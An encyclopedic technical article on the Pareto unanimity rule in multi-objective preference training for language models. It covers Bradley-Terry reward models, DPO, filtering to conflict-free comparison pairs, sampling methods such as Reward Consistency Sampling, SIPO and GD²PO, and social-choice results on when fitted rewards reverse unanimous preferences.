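# The Pareto unanimity rule in preference training: learning only from comparisons that every objective endorses

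## Comparisons, objectives and the weak Pareto principle

The Pareto unanimity rule is a way of choosing which comparisons a language model learns from when more than one standard applies to its answers. Developers train language models partly on pairs of responses, each labelled to show which response is better. Standards such as helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes favour different responses to the same prompt. Under the unanimity rule, the developer keeps only the pairs on which every standard favours the same response. The rule borrows from the weak Pareto principle in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking. Under that principle, if everyone prefers x to y, the group's ranking must put x above y.

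### Learning from comparisons

A language model first learns to continue text from a huge body of writing, then learns the format of instruction and answer from worked examples, and only then is trained on preferences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes preference training as the stage for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. One of his examples is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Neither is the correct answer, but a reader can still like one better. For this stage, InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used 33,000 prompts, while Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million pairs.

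The unit of this data is the comparison, or preference pair: one prompt, two responses, and a label for the better one. The label may come from a person or from another model. Either way it is only a label, and training needs a number to push up. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired choices from the 1950s. It supposes that each response y has a reward r(y), and that a judge picks y₁ over y₂ with probability

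P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every reward leaves these probabilities the same.

A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns such a number. Developers usually make one by adding a small output layer to a language model and training it to minimise −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), averaged over the comparisons, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other one. The loss falls as r(y_w) increases relative to r(y_l).

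The next step is to make the language model produce responses with high reward. Write π(y) for the probability that the model gives response y, and π_ref(y) for the same probability in the reference model, which is the model as it stood before preference training. The standard aim is to maximise

average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term penalizes the new model for moving away from the reference model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the new model's own responses, and it is zero when the two models coincide. The constant β controls the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for including it. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and without the penalty the new model tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

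This problem has an exact solution, and it takes only a few lines to find. Put both terms under one average, so that the model maximises the average of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Dividing by −β turns this into minimising the average of

log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ].

The expression under the fraction bar is almost a probability distribution. It lacks only a constant Z, its own sum over all responses, to make it add up to one. After dividing by Z, the average becomes the KL divergence between π and that distribution, minus log Z, which the model cannot influence. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two arguments are the same. Hence the best model is

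π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Under the formula, the odds of y₁ against y₂ in the trained model are the odds in the reference model multiplied by exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β), so equal rewards leave the odds unchanged. Suppose the reference model writes y₂ twice as often as y₁, but the reward of y₁ is higher by 1. With β = 0.5, the multiplier is about 7.4, and the trained model writes y₁ nearly four times as often as y₂. With β = 2, the multiplier is only about 1.6, so the trained model still writes y₂ more often despite its lower reward.

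Direct preference optimization, or DPO, gets to the same place without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around and wrote the reward in terms of the model:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Since Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, it cancels from the Bradley-Terry gap. What remains is a loss that depends on the two language models alone:

L = −log σ( β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] ).

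Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, and the step is larger when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning methods still do slightly better in most controlled tests, but DPO remains widely used because it is much simpler. With either approach, the loss has one term per comparison, and a pair outside the dataset contributes no term.

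### Objectives as voters

All of this assumes one label per pair. An objective is a standard for judging responses, so a pair judged on two objectives has two labels. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026), each objective scores both responses and the higher score wins, so each pair yields one comparison per objective, except that ties are dropped. A pair is unanimous when every objective prefers the same response, and it is a conflict pair when at least two objectives prefer different ones. The conflict rate is the share of jointly labelled pairs that conflict. Many datasets label the same responses for every objective because this simplifies the annotators' work, as *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) notes.

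Standard pipelines encode the objectives as a single reward or binary label, and *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, objects that this obscures trade-offs which depend on context. Someone still makes those trade-offs, perhaps a developer who sets weights or an annotator who chooses between a helpful but risky answer and a safe but thin one. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls this latitude "alignment discretion". It distinguishes three cases: consensus among the principles, conflict between them, and indifference, where no principle favours either response. Annotators must use their own judgment in the last two cases. Writing more specific principles doesn't easily eliminate this discretion, because it may reduce conflict but increase indifference. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), drawing on the same line of work, reports that conflict and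 indifference make up a surprisingly large part of real alignment data.

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) start from methods such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which written principles guide the comparison of responses, and treat each principle as a voter. The helpfulness principle counts as a vote for the more helpful response, and the harmlessness principle as a vote for the less harmful one. A minimal requirement for the reward model is then that it respects every comparison on which all the voters agree. They think this requirement suits a short list of principles better than a large group of human raters, because unanimous agreement becomes less likely as the number of raters grows.

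The formal vocabulary comes from the older framework of the economist Kenneth Arrow, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lays out. Each voter ranks the alternatives, and a profile is a list of these rankings, one per voter. Aggregation is a function that maps profiles to collective rankings. Weak Pareto requires that, for any profile and any alternatives x and y, if every voter strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x strictly above y. Arrow thought that someone could dispute this condition only from "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". Amartya Sen disputed it, partly because it lets preferences alone determine the ranking and excludes other considerations, such as rights.

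Arrow's defence of weak Pareto does not carry over directly to objectives, because an objective such as harmlessness is not a person and loses nothing when a developer overrules it. The case for weak Pareto among objectives has to be that they are the developer's own reasons, so if they all support x over y, the developer has no reason to choose y. This is a good argument if the list of objectives is complete, but it is weaker if the list omits some of the developer's reasons.

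Response x Pareto-dominates response y if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. It strictly dominates y if it is better on every objective. The weak Pareto principle applies only to strict dominance, but data filters are often a little looser. Reward Consistency Sampling, as *STAGE* (2026) describes it, keeps a pair if the winner scores at least as high as the loser on every objective, so it also keeps pairs in which the winner is better on one objective and tied on the rest.

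### The principle and the rule

Take four responses to one prompt, with scores out of ten on two objectives. A high harmlessness score means a safe response.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 5 |

Four responses make six pairs, and they split evenly.

| Pair | Helpfulness prefers | Harmlessness prefers | Kind of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
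| A, C | A | A | unanimous |
| B, C | B | B | unanimous |
| B, D | B | B | unanimous |
| A, B | A | B | conflict |
| A, D | A | D | conflict |
| C, D | C | D | conflict |

Weak Pareto requires only that A rank above C, and B above both C and D. Of the 24 ways to order four responses without ties, five meet these requirements: ABCD, ABDC, BACD, BADC and BDAC. Each conflict pair appears in both orders among these five. Adding the two scores gives A 12, B 11, D 8 and C 6, so A comes first. Weighting helpfulness at 0.3 and harmlessness at 0.7 gives B 5.7, A 4.8, D 4.4 and C 2.6, so B comes first. Both methods satisfy weak Pareto, as does any weighted sum with positive weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that majority voting and the Borda count, which awards points by rank, also satisfy it. A developer who accepts the principle can therefore still choose among many methods.

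The unanimity rule is a method that goes further than the principle. It ranks x above y when all voters agree, and *only* then. In the example it orders three pairs and leaves A-B, A-D and C-D unranked. An unranked pair is different from a tie, which means that the two responses are equally good. A ranking with unranked pairs is incomplete, so it fails another of Arrow's conditions, which requires every pair to be either ordered or tied. The appeal of respecting unanimity doesn't justify leaving a pair unranked when the voters disagree, so that choice needs a separate defence.

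Filtering a dataset down to its unanimous pairs applies the unanimity rule. The trainer receives A over C, B over C and B over D, and nothing about the other three pairs. The literature seldom describes filtering this way. *STAGE* classes Reward Consistency Sampling as a "data-centric" approach and reports that few pairs survive when there are fifteen objectives. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) describes a common practice in training image generators, which is to generate images until one beats the others on every axis, and it also criticises training on non-conflicting pairs as a waste of samples. Both labels on A-B are correct, since A is more helpful and B is safer, but this view treats the conflict as something like a labelling error. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) is more accurate when it objects that such a dataset discards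 every point at which the objectives show a meaningful trade-off.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) arrived at the filter through aggregation theory in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They wanted a model that maximises the average reward across several types of user, and proved that a version of DPO can find it by training only on samples where one user of each type has voted and all the votes agree. With more than three types, no loss of the same general form can find it without discarding the disagreements. The proof depends on noise in the votes. Their voters follow the Bradley-Terry model, so a type that mildly prefers A will sometimes vote for B. Even a contested pair therefore gets some unanimous votes, and how often these favour A or B shows whose preference is stronger. Fixed scores don't provide this information. However often a developer rescores A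 and B in the table, A wins on helpfulness and B on harmlessness, so the pair never enters the training set.

The trained model will still rank A and B. A reward model gives each a different score. A model trained with DPO assigns each a probability, and the shift in that probability from the reference model amounts to a reward. No annotator used discretion on this pair and no developer set a weight for it, which leaves open what determines the ranking.

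## Building a training set of comparisons on which all objectives agree

To build the training set, the developer has to score every response on every objective, decide what counts as agreement when scores tie or nearly tie, and find more pairs if too few are unanimous. Several of these decisions bring back the weighting of objectives that keeping only unanimous pairs appears to avoid.

### Scores, ties and margins

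Scores can come from a person, a rule or a model. Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, often train one DPO model per objective and use the real-valued reward implied by its probabilities. *STAGE* gets all fifteen of its scores from one query to a large language model. The source determines how often two responses tie, since ties are common with whole-number grades from 1 to 10 but very rare with real-valued rewards.

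If there are no ties, strict and ordinary dominance select the same pairs. Coarse scores produce more ties, so the two rules can select very different sets. Suppose two independent objectives each tie on half of all pairs. Strict dominance requires both objectives to score the two responses differently (a 25% chance) and to favor the same one (50%), so it keeps 12.5% of pairs. Ordinary dominance also keeps the 50% of pairs on which exactly one objective scores the responses differently. The weak Pareto principle covers only the 12.5%. For the additional 50%, a single objective determines the label, and the developer treats a tie on the other as consent.

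Xu and colleagues use the strict version of the rule, which excludes pairs that tie on any objective. They call it reward consistency, and it is stricter than the paraphrase in *STAGE*. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* also excludes pairs with equal scores on either of its two objectives when it prepares the HelpSteer dataset.

Near-ties need a rule too. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* sorts each score into one of 100 bins and counts two images in the same bin as tied. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which documents a family of Japanese language models, describes a working pipeline, although most of the pipeline's data uses a single helpfulness grade from 1 to 10. The pipeline pairs the best response to a prompt with the worst and picks at random among responses that share the top or bottom grade. For safety data it also requires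 a top grade above 3 and a gap of at least 1, and it discards pairs in which one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

The main reason to require a margin is scoring error, which matters more as the number of objectives grows. Suppose the objectives are independent and the scorer gets each preference wrong 10% of the time, also independently. When two objectives appear to favour the same response, the probability that both actually do is 0.9² = 81%. With ten objectives, it falls to 0.9¹⁰ = 35%, so most pairs in the "unanimous" dataset would be conflict pairs. A small error can reverse the direction of a preference when the gap is narrow. Xu and colleagues argue that their method tolerates noise because it uses only the direction of each preference, not its size, but this holds only for wide gaps. In their test on a small model, a minimum reward gap of 0.2 improved both measures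 slightly, from 80.8 to 82.1 on harmlessness and from 62.0 to 62.4 on helpfulness.

A poor answer can still win by the required margin if the other answer is even worse on every objective. Xu and colleagues also tried requiring a minimum score for the winner, which raised helpfulness a little further, to 62.6, but lowered harmlessness to 79.0.

### How many pairs survive

If k objectives are independent and never tie, each prefers either response with probability 1/2. All of them prefer the first response with probability (1/2)^k, and all prefer the second with the same probability, so the share of unanimous pairs is

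2 · (1/2)^k = 2^(1−k).

This is 50% for two objectives, 25% for three, 6.25% for five and 0.2% for ten.

Real objectives are rarely independent. For two of them there is a neat formula, provided the scores are normally distributed with correlation ρ. Let D₁ and D₂ be the gaps between two responses on the two objectives. The gaps have the same correlation as the scores, so up to scale D₁ = X and D₂ = ρX + √(1−ρ²)·Y, where X and Y are independent standard normal variables. The point (X, Y) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. D₁ is positive on one side of a line through the origin and D₂ is positive on one side of another such line. These two half-planes overlap in a wedge of angle π − arccos ρ, and an equal wedge opposite covers the case in which both gaps are negative. Together the wedges take up this share of the circle:

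P(unanimous) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

A correlation of 0.5 leaves 67% of pairs and a correlation of −0.5 leaves 33%.

The table compares the independent case with published counts. The counts for HelpSteer2 come from Xu and colleagues, those for BeaverTails and HelpSteer from *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, and the count for images from *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment*.

| Data | Objectives | Unanimous if independent | Observed without conflict |
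|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness and harmlessness | 2 | 50% | 40% |
| BeaverTails, helpfulness and harmlessness | 2 | 50% | 46% |
| HelpSteer | 3 | 25% | 88% |
| HelpSteer | 5 | 6% | 82% |
| Pick-a-Pic images | 5 | 6% | 18% |

Under the formula, the 60% failure rate in HelpSteer2 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.31 and the BeaverTails figure to about −0.12. Helpfulness and harmlessness therefore conflict only mildly in both datasets. A good answer tends to have all of HelpSteer's attributes, such as correctness and coherence. In HelpSteer2, though, the dataset's own label fixes the winner, so a pair can fail because the scorer disagrees with the label, even if the objectives don't conflict.

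In *STAGE*, requiring strict dominance on fifteen objectives left fewer than 2,000 pairs from a dataset of 20,000 prompts. If the objectives had been independent, with one pair per prompt, about one pair would have survived. The filter still left too little data for a fair comparison with other methods, so the experiment used a looser version.

Pairs on which all objectives agree are better training data than an equal number of pairs that include conflicts. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment* compares image generators trained on equally large subsets and reports how often their images beat those of the untuned model, averaged over six automatic measures. The win rate was 78.7% with conflict-free pairs, 66.7% with random pairs and 59.0% with conflict pairs only. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* reports a similar result for text. With the dataset size fixed, performance on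 both objectives falls as the share of conflict pairs rises from 0 to 90%.

Conflict pairs may still be useful. The best image generator, at 81.1%, was trained on random pairs, along with a note of which measures each image had won. In the text experiment, removing conflict pairs generally narrowed the range of trade-offs that developers could produce by weighting the objectives differently.

### Sampling until a pair survives

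To avoid losing most of the prompts, a developer can generate more responses. Xu and colleagues do this in Reward Consistency Sampling, which builds on their strict test. For each prompt, they sample eight new responses, add the original two, score all ten on every objective, and discard every pair that fails the test. They then pick one of the remaining pairs.

Ten responses to a prompt make 45 pairs. With two objectives, every pair is lost only if harmlessness ranks the ten responses in exactly the reverse order of helpfulness. If the objectives are independent, the chance of that is 1 in 10!, or about one in 3.6 million. With three independent objectives, the expected number of unanimous pairs per prompt is 45/4, or about 11. With ten independent objectives it is 0.09, so at least nine prompts in ten would still yield nothing. Xu and colleagues tested two to four objectives with up to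 sixteen samples per prompt, and the share of prompts without a usable pair shrank as the samples increased. The extra computing time was modest. For 10,000 prompts, sampling took 15 minutes on eight GPUs and training took 40.

Sampling restores the size of the dataset but not the lost comparisons. Each conflict pair is replaced by a pair in which one answer is worse on both objectives, so the conflict still contributes nothing to the loss.

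When Xu and colleagues train for one objective after another, they use the surviving pair with the largest gap on the current objective. When they train for all objectives at once, they use the pair with the largest weighted sum of gaps (w₁ times the gap on the first objective, plus w₂ times the gap on the second, and so on), so the developer still has to set weights.

The four responses from the earlier example show what the weights do. The unanimous pairs have these gaps:

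| Winner, loser | Helpfulness gap | Harmlessness gap | Equal weights | Weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 5 | 1 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| B, C | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| B, D | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

With equal weights, the model learns from A over C, so its example of a good answer is A, the helpful but risky one. With more weight on harmlessness, it learns from B over C, so its example is B, the safer one. Both comparisons satisfy the unanimity rule, so the rule doesn't determine which one to use.

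The effect also appears in the trained models. Xu and colleagues varied the weights but kept the unanimity test. With 0.8 on harmlessness and 0.2 on helpfulness, the model had a harmless rate of 97.5% and a helpful win rate of 71.1%. Reversing the weights gave 93.8% and 78.8%. In a separate experiment on HelpSteer2 prompts, training on a random unanimous pair per prompt gave 86.7% and 55.0%, while training on the unanimous pair with the largest helpfulness gap gave 84.2% and 62.9%. The developer's choice among unanimous pairs therefore affects the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness.

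### The gradient lemma and the results

Xu and colleagues support their test with a lemma about MODPO and SPO, two versions of DPO for several objectives. Both train on the comparisons of one objective and bring in the other as a margin. Let y_w be the response that objective 1 prefers. Write D for log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)], and Δr₂ for r₂(y_w) − r₂(y_l), the gap on objective 2. With weights w₁ and w₂, the loss on a pair is

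L = −log σ( (β/w₁)·D − (w₂/w₁)·Δr₂ ).

Differentiating gives a training step proportional to

(β/w₁) · σ( (w₂/w₁)·Δr₂ − (β/w₁)·D ) · ∇[log π(y_w) − log π(y_l)].

The gradient on the right sets the direction of the step and doesn't include objective 2, which affects only the step's length, through the sigmoid. At the start of training D is zero, so with equal weights the sigmoid is 0.5 if objective 2 scores y_w and y_l equally, 0.73 if it scores y_w higher by 1, and 0.27 if it scores y_l higher by 1. The step is therefore longer than it would be with objective 1 alone when the two objectives agree, and shorter when they disagree.

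By the lemma, objective 2's contribution to the gradient never opposes objective 1's gradient if and only if the pair is reward-consistent. Ties are a small exception. A tied pair fails the strict test but adds nothing to the gradient that could oppose objective 1, so the lemma actually characterises ordinary dominance.

The lemma is narrower than it may sound. A conflict pair still moves the model towards objective 1's favourite, only more slowly. More importantly, the lemma concerns a single pair, and all prompts share the same parameters. To first order, a step on pair p changes the log-odds of another pair q in proportion to the inner product g_p · g_q, where g is ∇[log π(y_w) − log π(y_l)] for each pair. The lemma doesn't restrict that product. For example, both objectives may favour a fuller answer to a question about cooking, but learning to give fuller answers could also make the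 model more forthcoming when someone asks how to make a weapon. Xu and colleagues nonetheless present reward consistency as ensuring improvement on every objective, which doesn't follow from the lemma.

Their main experiment shows the gap. They first trained a LLaMA-3 model for harmlessness, then trained it for helpfulness on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, choosing the pairs in different ways. The harmless rate is how often a safety classifier accepts the model's responses to harmful requests. The helpful win rate is how often GPT-4o prefers the model's answers to those it gave before any preference training.

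| Data for the helpfulness stage | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (harmlessness training only) | 90.38 | 35.90 |
| Original UltraFeedback pairs | 56.53 | 72.29 |
| Original pairs mixed with harmlessness data | 76.53 | 63.72 |
| New samples, largest average-reward gap | 74.57 | 66.88 |
| Reward Consistency Sampling | 84.42 | 71.13 |

Compared with the original data, Reward Consistency Sampling keeps almost all of the helpfulness and avoids most of the damage to harmlessness. But harmlessness still fell six points from its level before the helpfulness stage, even though every training pair had passed the harmlessness test. Scoring errors may explain part of the fall, and so may effects across prompts.

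The experiment with simultaneous training best separates the effect of unanimity from the effect of fresh, well-scored responses. The rival sampling method in that experiment picks its pair by the same weighted gap and differs only in skipping the unanimity test. The original data gave a harmless rate of 56.2% and a helpful win rate of 71.1%. Sampling without the test gave 94.0% and 70.1%, and adding the test gave 96.3% and 77.0%. Nearly all of the gain in harmlessness therefore came from the new samples. The test added about two points of harmlessness and seven of helpfulness.

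Xu and colleagues also tried relaxing the rule by adding pairs with a small violation, in which the winner loses slightly on one objective. In the UltraFeedback experiment, a 10% share of these pairs lowered the model's harmless rate from 84.4% to 82.1% and raised its helpful rate from 71.1% to 73.0%. At a 20% share, the model was 75.0% harmless and 74.3% helpful. Another option is to drop one objective from the test. In an experiment with truthfulness as a third objective, dropping the helpfulness requirement raised the harmless rate from 62.1% to 72.3% and lowered helpfulness by three points, while dropping the harmlessness requirement raised helpfulness and lowered harmlessness. Both relaxations let a developer adjust the trade-off, but the developer can't tell in advance how much of one objective a given setting will give up for the other.

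### Writing a response that beats both

SIPO, the method in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, starts from the conflict pairs that a filter would throw away. For a conflict between a and b, SIPO looks for a third response c that beats both on every objective, then trains on c over a and c over b. In the running example, a response that scored 10 on helpfulness and 7 on harmlessness would beat both A and B on every objective.

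The procedure begins with one DPO model per objective. SIPO blends the models' next-word predictions in several proportions and samples a response from each blend. A model then reviews each response, suggests improvements and rewrites it. SIPO keeps a rewritten response only if all the DPO models, and merged versions of them that represent different weightings, score it above both original responses. If several candidates pass, the one with the highest average reward becomes c. SIPO obtained 2,102 such responses from 2,500 conflict pairs in BeaverTails and 369 from 582 pairs in HelpSteer.

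The filter was the most valuable step. Replacing it with a random choice among the rewritten responses hurt results more than skipping the rewriting did. SIPO raised the average BeaverTails reward over the baselines by 2.1 for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness.

The models that score the new responses in the quality check are related to the models that write them, so they may share the same blind spots. When separate reward models scored the BeaverTails responses, the new ones were much more harmless on average than even the safer originals, but about 0.4 points less helpful than the more helpful originals. Many of the new responses therefore probably did not beat both originals by this measure. On HelpSteer, the new responses scored higher on both objectives.

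Even a perfect c doesn't settle whether a or b should rank higher, because training on c over a and c over b only lowers both relative to c. This matters whenever the model can't produce c. For some requests, no answer is both more helpful than the risky one and safer than the refusal.

### Filtering during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of pairs to filter. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. With several rewards, a developer can compute an advantage for each objective and add them up, but then a response that is far above average on one objective and far below on another gets a total advantage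 near zero.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD2PO*, drop such responses from the update. In the hard version of their method, GD²PO, a response stays only if none of its advantages have opposite signs, and an advantage of zero counts as neutral. A softer version computes

|Σ wᵢAᵢ| / Σ |wᵢAᵢ|,

where Aᵢ is the advantage on objective i. The ratio is 1 when all advantages point the same way and 0 when they cancel completely, and a response stays if its ratio exceeds a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.8. GD²PO also scales down the update for a prompt in proportion to the share of responses it dropped.

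On a benchmark for calling software tools, with rewards for correctness and length of reasoning, the hard version raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 61.6% to 62.9%. This gain is smaller than the standard deviation over five runs, which was between 1.5 and 2 points. With helpfulness and safety as the objectives, the average reward of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 5.60 to 5.70, and both objectives improved. This second evaluation used the same reward models as the training.

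GD²PO applies a kind of unanimity rule, but it compares each response with the group's average instead of with another response. This makes a surprising difference. Treat A, B, C and D as one group. The means are 5.25 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness. A is above average on helpfulness and below on harmlessness, so the hard rule drops it. D is the reverse and goes too. B, with 5 and 6, is just below average on helpfulness, so it also goes, even though it beats both C and D on everything. Only C remains, and all that training can do is make C less likely. If A had scored 6 on helpfulness instead of 9, the mean would have been 4.5 and B would have stayed. (The softer rule keeps B in the original group too, with a ratio of 0.84.)

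In *GPDPO*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Reward Consistency Sampling, measured how often this happens. They held a set of responses fixed and changed the others in the group. Expanding the group from 4 to 64 responses changed 16% of the filtering decisions with two rewards and 27% with three. Replacing the other three responses in a group of four changed 9% and 16%, respectively. Pairwise dominance doesn't have this problem because whether B beats C depends only on B and C. Arrow required the same property of voting rules and called it independence of irrelevant alternatives.

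The dropped responses also contained usable information. With two rewards, 23% of them made exactly the right tool calls, and 88% either dominated or were dominated by at least one of the other three responses in their group. GPDPO keeps GD²PO's filter for the main update but adds a loss much like DPO's on every dominance pair that involves a dropped response. The reference model in this loss is the model that wrote the responses, refreshed at each round. In the running example, GPDPO would recover all three unanimous pairs.

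GPDPO uses ordinary dominance, which allows ties and so yields far more pairs than strict dominance. Based on its logs from a GD²PO training run with rewards for correctness and length, strict dominance would have yielded 6,374 pairs and ordinary dominance 52,421. Nearly 88% of the larger set involves a tie. In 29,229 pairs, more than half the set, the two responses are equally correct and the one with more reasoning wins. In another 16,818, the lengths tie and the more correct response wins.

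The larger set also gave better results on a benchmark of 597 questions:

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GD²PO, no recovered pairs | 62.48% |
| GPDPO, ordinary dominance | 64.99% |
| GPDPO, strict dominance | 63.48% |
| GPDPO, pairs ordered by summed score | 61.81% |

Ordering pairs by summed score brings back conflict pairs, and accuracy was slightly lower than with no recovered pairs. Xu, Chen and colleagues conclude that the extra pairs are useful because the rewards agree on them. The ordering of the four results fits that view, but the differences are small. Ordinary dominance beat strict dominance by nine questions and the summed score by nineteen, and each result comes from one evaluation of one training run.

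The case for ordinary dominance is stronger when one objective is a coarse safety score. Most everyday prompts have no unsafe answer, so nearly all their responses tie on safety, and strict dominance would remove those prompts from the dataset. Ordinary dominance keeps them and ranks their responses by helpfulness. However, when two responses have the same safety grade but one is slightly more dangerous, the more dangerous one can be preferred because it is more helpful, and the pair enters the dataset as one without conflict.

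## What happens to unanimous preferences when all comparisons are used

A developer might reasonably skip the filter, train on every comparison and expect the unanimous preferences to survive, since no label contradicts them.

If each response had its own freely adjustable reward, training on all comparisons would preserve unanimous preferences. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that Bradley-Terry training then ranks responses by Borda count, which is each response's average win rate against the others. Suppose every voter prefers x to y. Any voter who prefers y to a third response z must also prefer x to z, so x does at least as well as y against every other response. Since x also wins every direct comparison with y, it has a higher average win rate and therefore a higher reward.

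A real reward model scores every response with the same parameters, so adjusting one reward during training also moves others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this is enough to violate unanimity, meaning the model can score a response below one that everyone likes less.

### Linear social choice

Ge and colleagues use the simplest model of this kind, which they call linear social choice. Each response has a feature vector x, a list of numbers such as a language model's internal summary of the text. The reward is the inner product ⟨θ, x⟩, a weighted sum of the features, and training chooses only the weights θ. Each voter i has a vector v_i and prefers x to y when ⟨v_i, x − y⟩ is positive, so the reward model could reproduce any single voter's ranking exactly.

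Ge and colleagues showed that a reward fitted by Bradley-Terry loss can rank y above x when every voter ranks x above y. The result covers every nondecreasing convex loss, apart from trivial cases, and holds even if the developer has every voter's complete ranking. Their proof uses six responses, three of them near-copies of the other three. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out a wrong parameter value in the proof, which is easy to correct.

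Hollender and Kraiczy reduced the construction to four responses, only one of which has a near-copy. The following example has the same structure. Its features are two scores out of 100, and helpfulness has two votes while harmlessness has one.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 10 | 80 | −0.31 |
| F | 11 | 85 | −0.33 |
| G | 30 | 20 | 0.11 |
| H | 90 | 10 | 0.56 |

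F beats E on both objectives. The other five pairs are conflict pairs, and the more helpful response wins each of them by two votes to one. Minimising the Bradley-Terry loss over all six pairs gives

r = 0.0067 · helpfulness − 0.0047 · harmlessness.

Harmlessness has a third of the votes but gets a negative weight, and F ends up below E. If each response had its own free reward parameter, F would have been well above E and level with G.

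The negative weight on harmlessness comes from the conflict pairs. G and H each beat E by two votes to one, but G leads E by 20 points on helpfulness and H leads by 80. A weight on helpfulness alone would predict a much more lopsided vote for H than for G. Harmlessness drops by 60 points in one case and 70 in the other, so penalising it helps to fit both votes. This adds very little loss on the pair E and F, which contributes 0.702, compared with 0.693 for a tie.

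Hollender and Kraiczy describe the general mechanism as a budget. On a conflict pair, the loss contains both log(1 + e^(−z)) and log(1 + e^z), where z is the gap in reward, so a large gap in either direction raises the loss. Disagreement therefore limits the length of θ. Comparisons that point in a common direction, or whose responses lie far apart, most influence how training uses that limited length. In the example, the difference between E and F is about 5 points long, while the other five differences are between 61 and 109.

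### Larger models and richer features

A linear reward with two features is a simple case, so Hollender and Kraiczy also studied more flexible rewards. For polynomials of any fixed degree d, they constructed a set of d(d+1) + 2 responses (8 for degree 2, 112 for degree 10) on which the best-fitting polynomial still reverses a unanimous preference. They proved a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, provided the parameters have a suitable finite bound. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers.

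All of these theorems fix the model first and then construct a dataset on which it fails. If the dataset is fixed first, the problem can disappear, because a polynomial of high enough degree can give each response its own reward, and then the Borda argument applies. The theorems rule out a guarantee for any model of fixed size, but they don't show how often a real reward model reverses a unanimous pair.

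*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) takes the amount by which a reward's loss exceeds the lowest loss any predictor of the votes could reach, and splits it into two parts. The embedding loss comes from responses that the features fail to distinguish, and the agreement cost comes from votes that no single reward can reproduce. Richer features shrink the embedding loss, but they also expose more of the voters' inconsistencies, so the agreement cost can grow. The same split applies to DPO.

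Their example has three responses in a cycle: y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁, each by two votes to one. To match the votes, each of the three reward gaps would have to be log 2, but the gaps around a cycle always sum to zero. The excess loss is all embedding loss if the features don't distinguish y₁ from y₃, and all agreement cost if they distinguish all three responses. The lowest achievable total is about 0.057 per pair in both cases, so here the richer features only convert embedding loss into agreement cost.

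In experiments with synthetic data and with people's preferences among jokes and types of sushi, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total at an intermediate number of dimensions. Adding features can't raise the best achievable loss, because a reward can leave any of them unused, so the rise at high dimensions probably comes from the fitting. The agreement cost comes from disagreement among voters. A reward that can distinguish all the responses and score them freely still ranks the unanimous pairs as the voters do.

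### More even data

The other approach is to change the comparisons and keep the model. With a linear reward, only the difference between a pair's two feature vectors matters. Its direction determines which voters prefer which response, and its length determines how strongly the pair affects the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that if the differences cover all directions evenly and have equal length, the fitted reward respects every unanimous preference, including those on pairs absent from the data. The theorem requires at least two voters with distinct directions.

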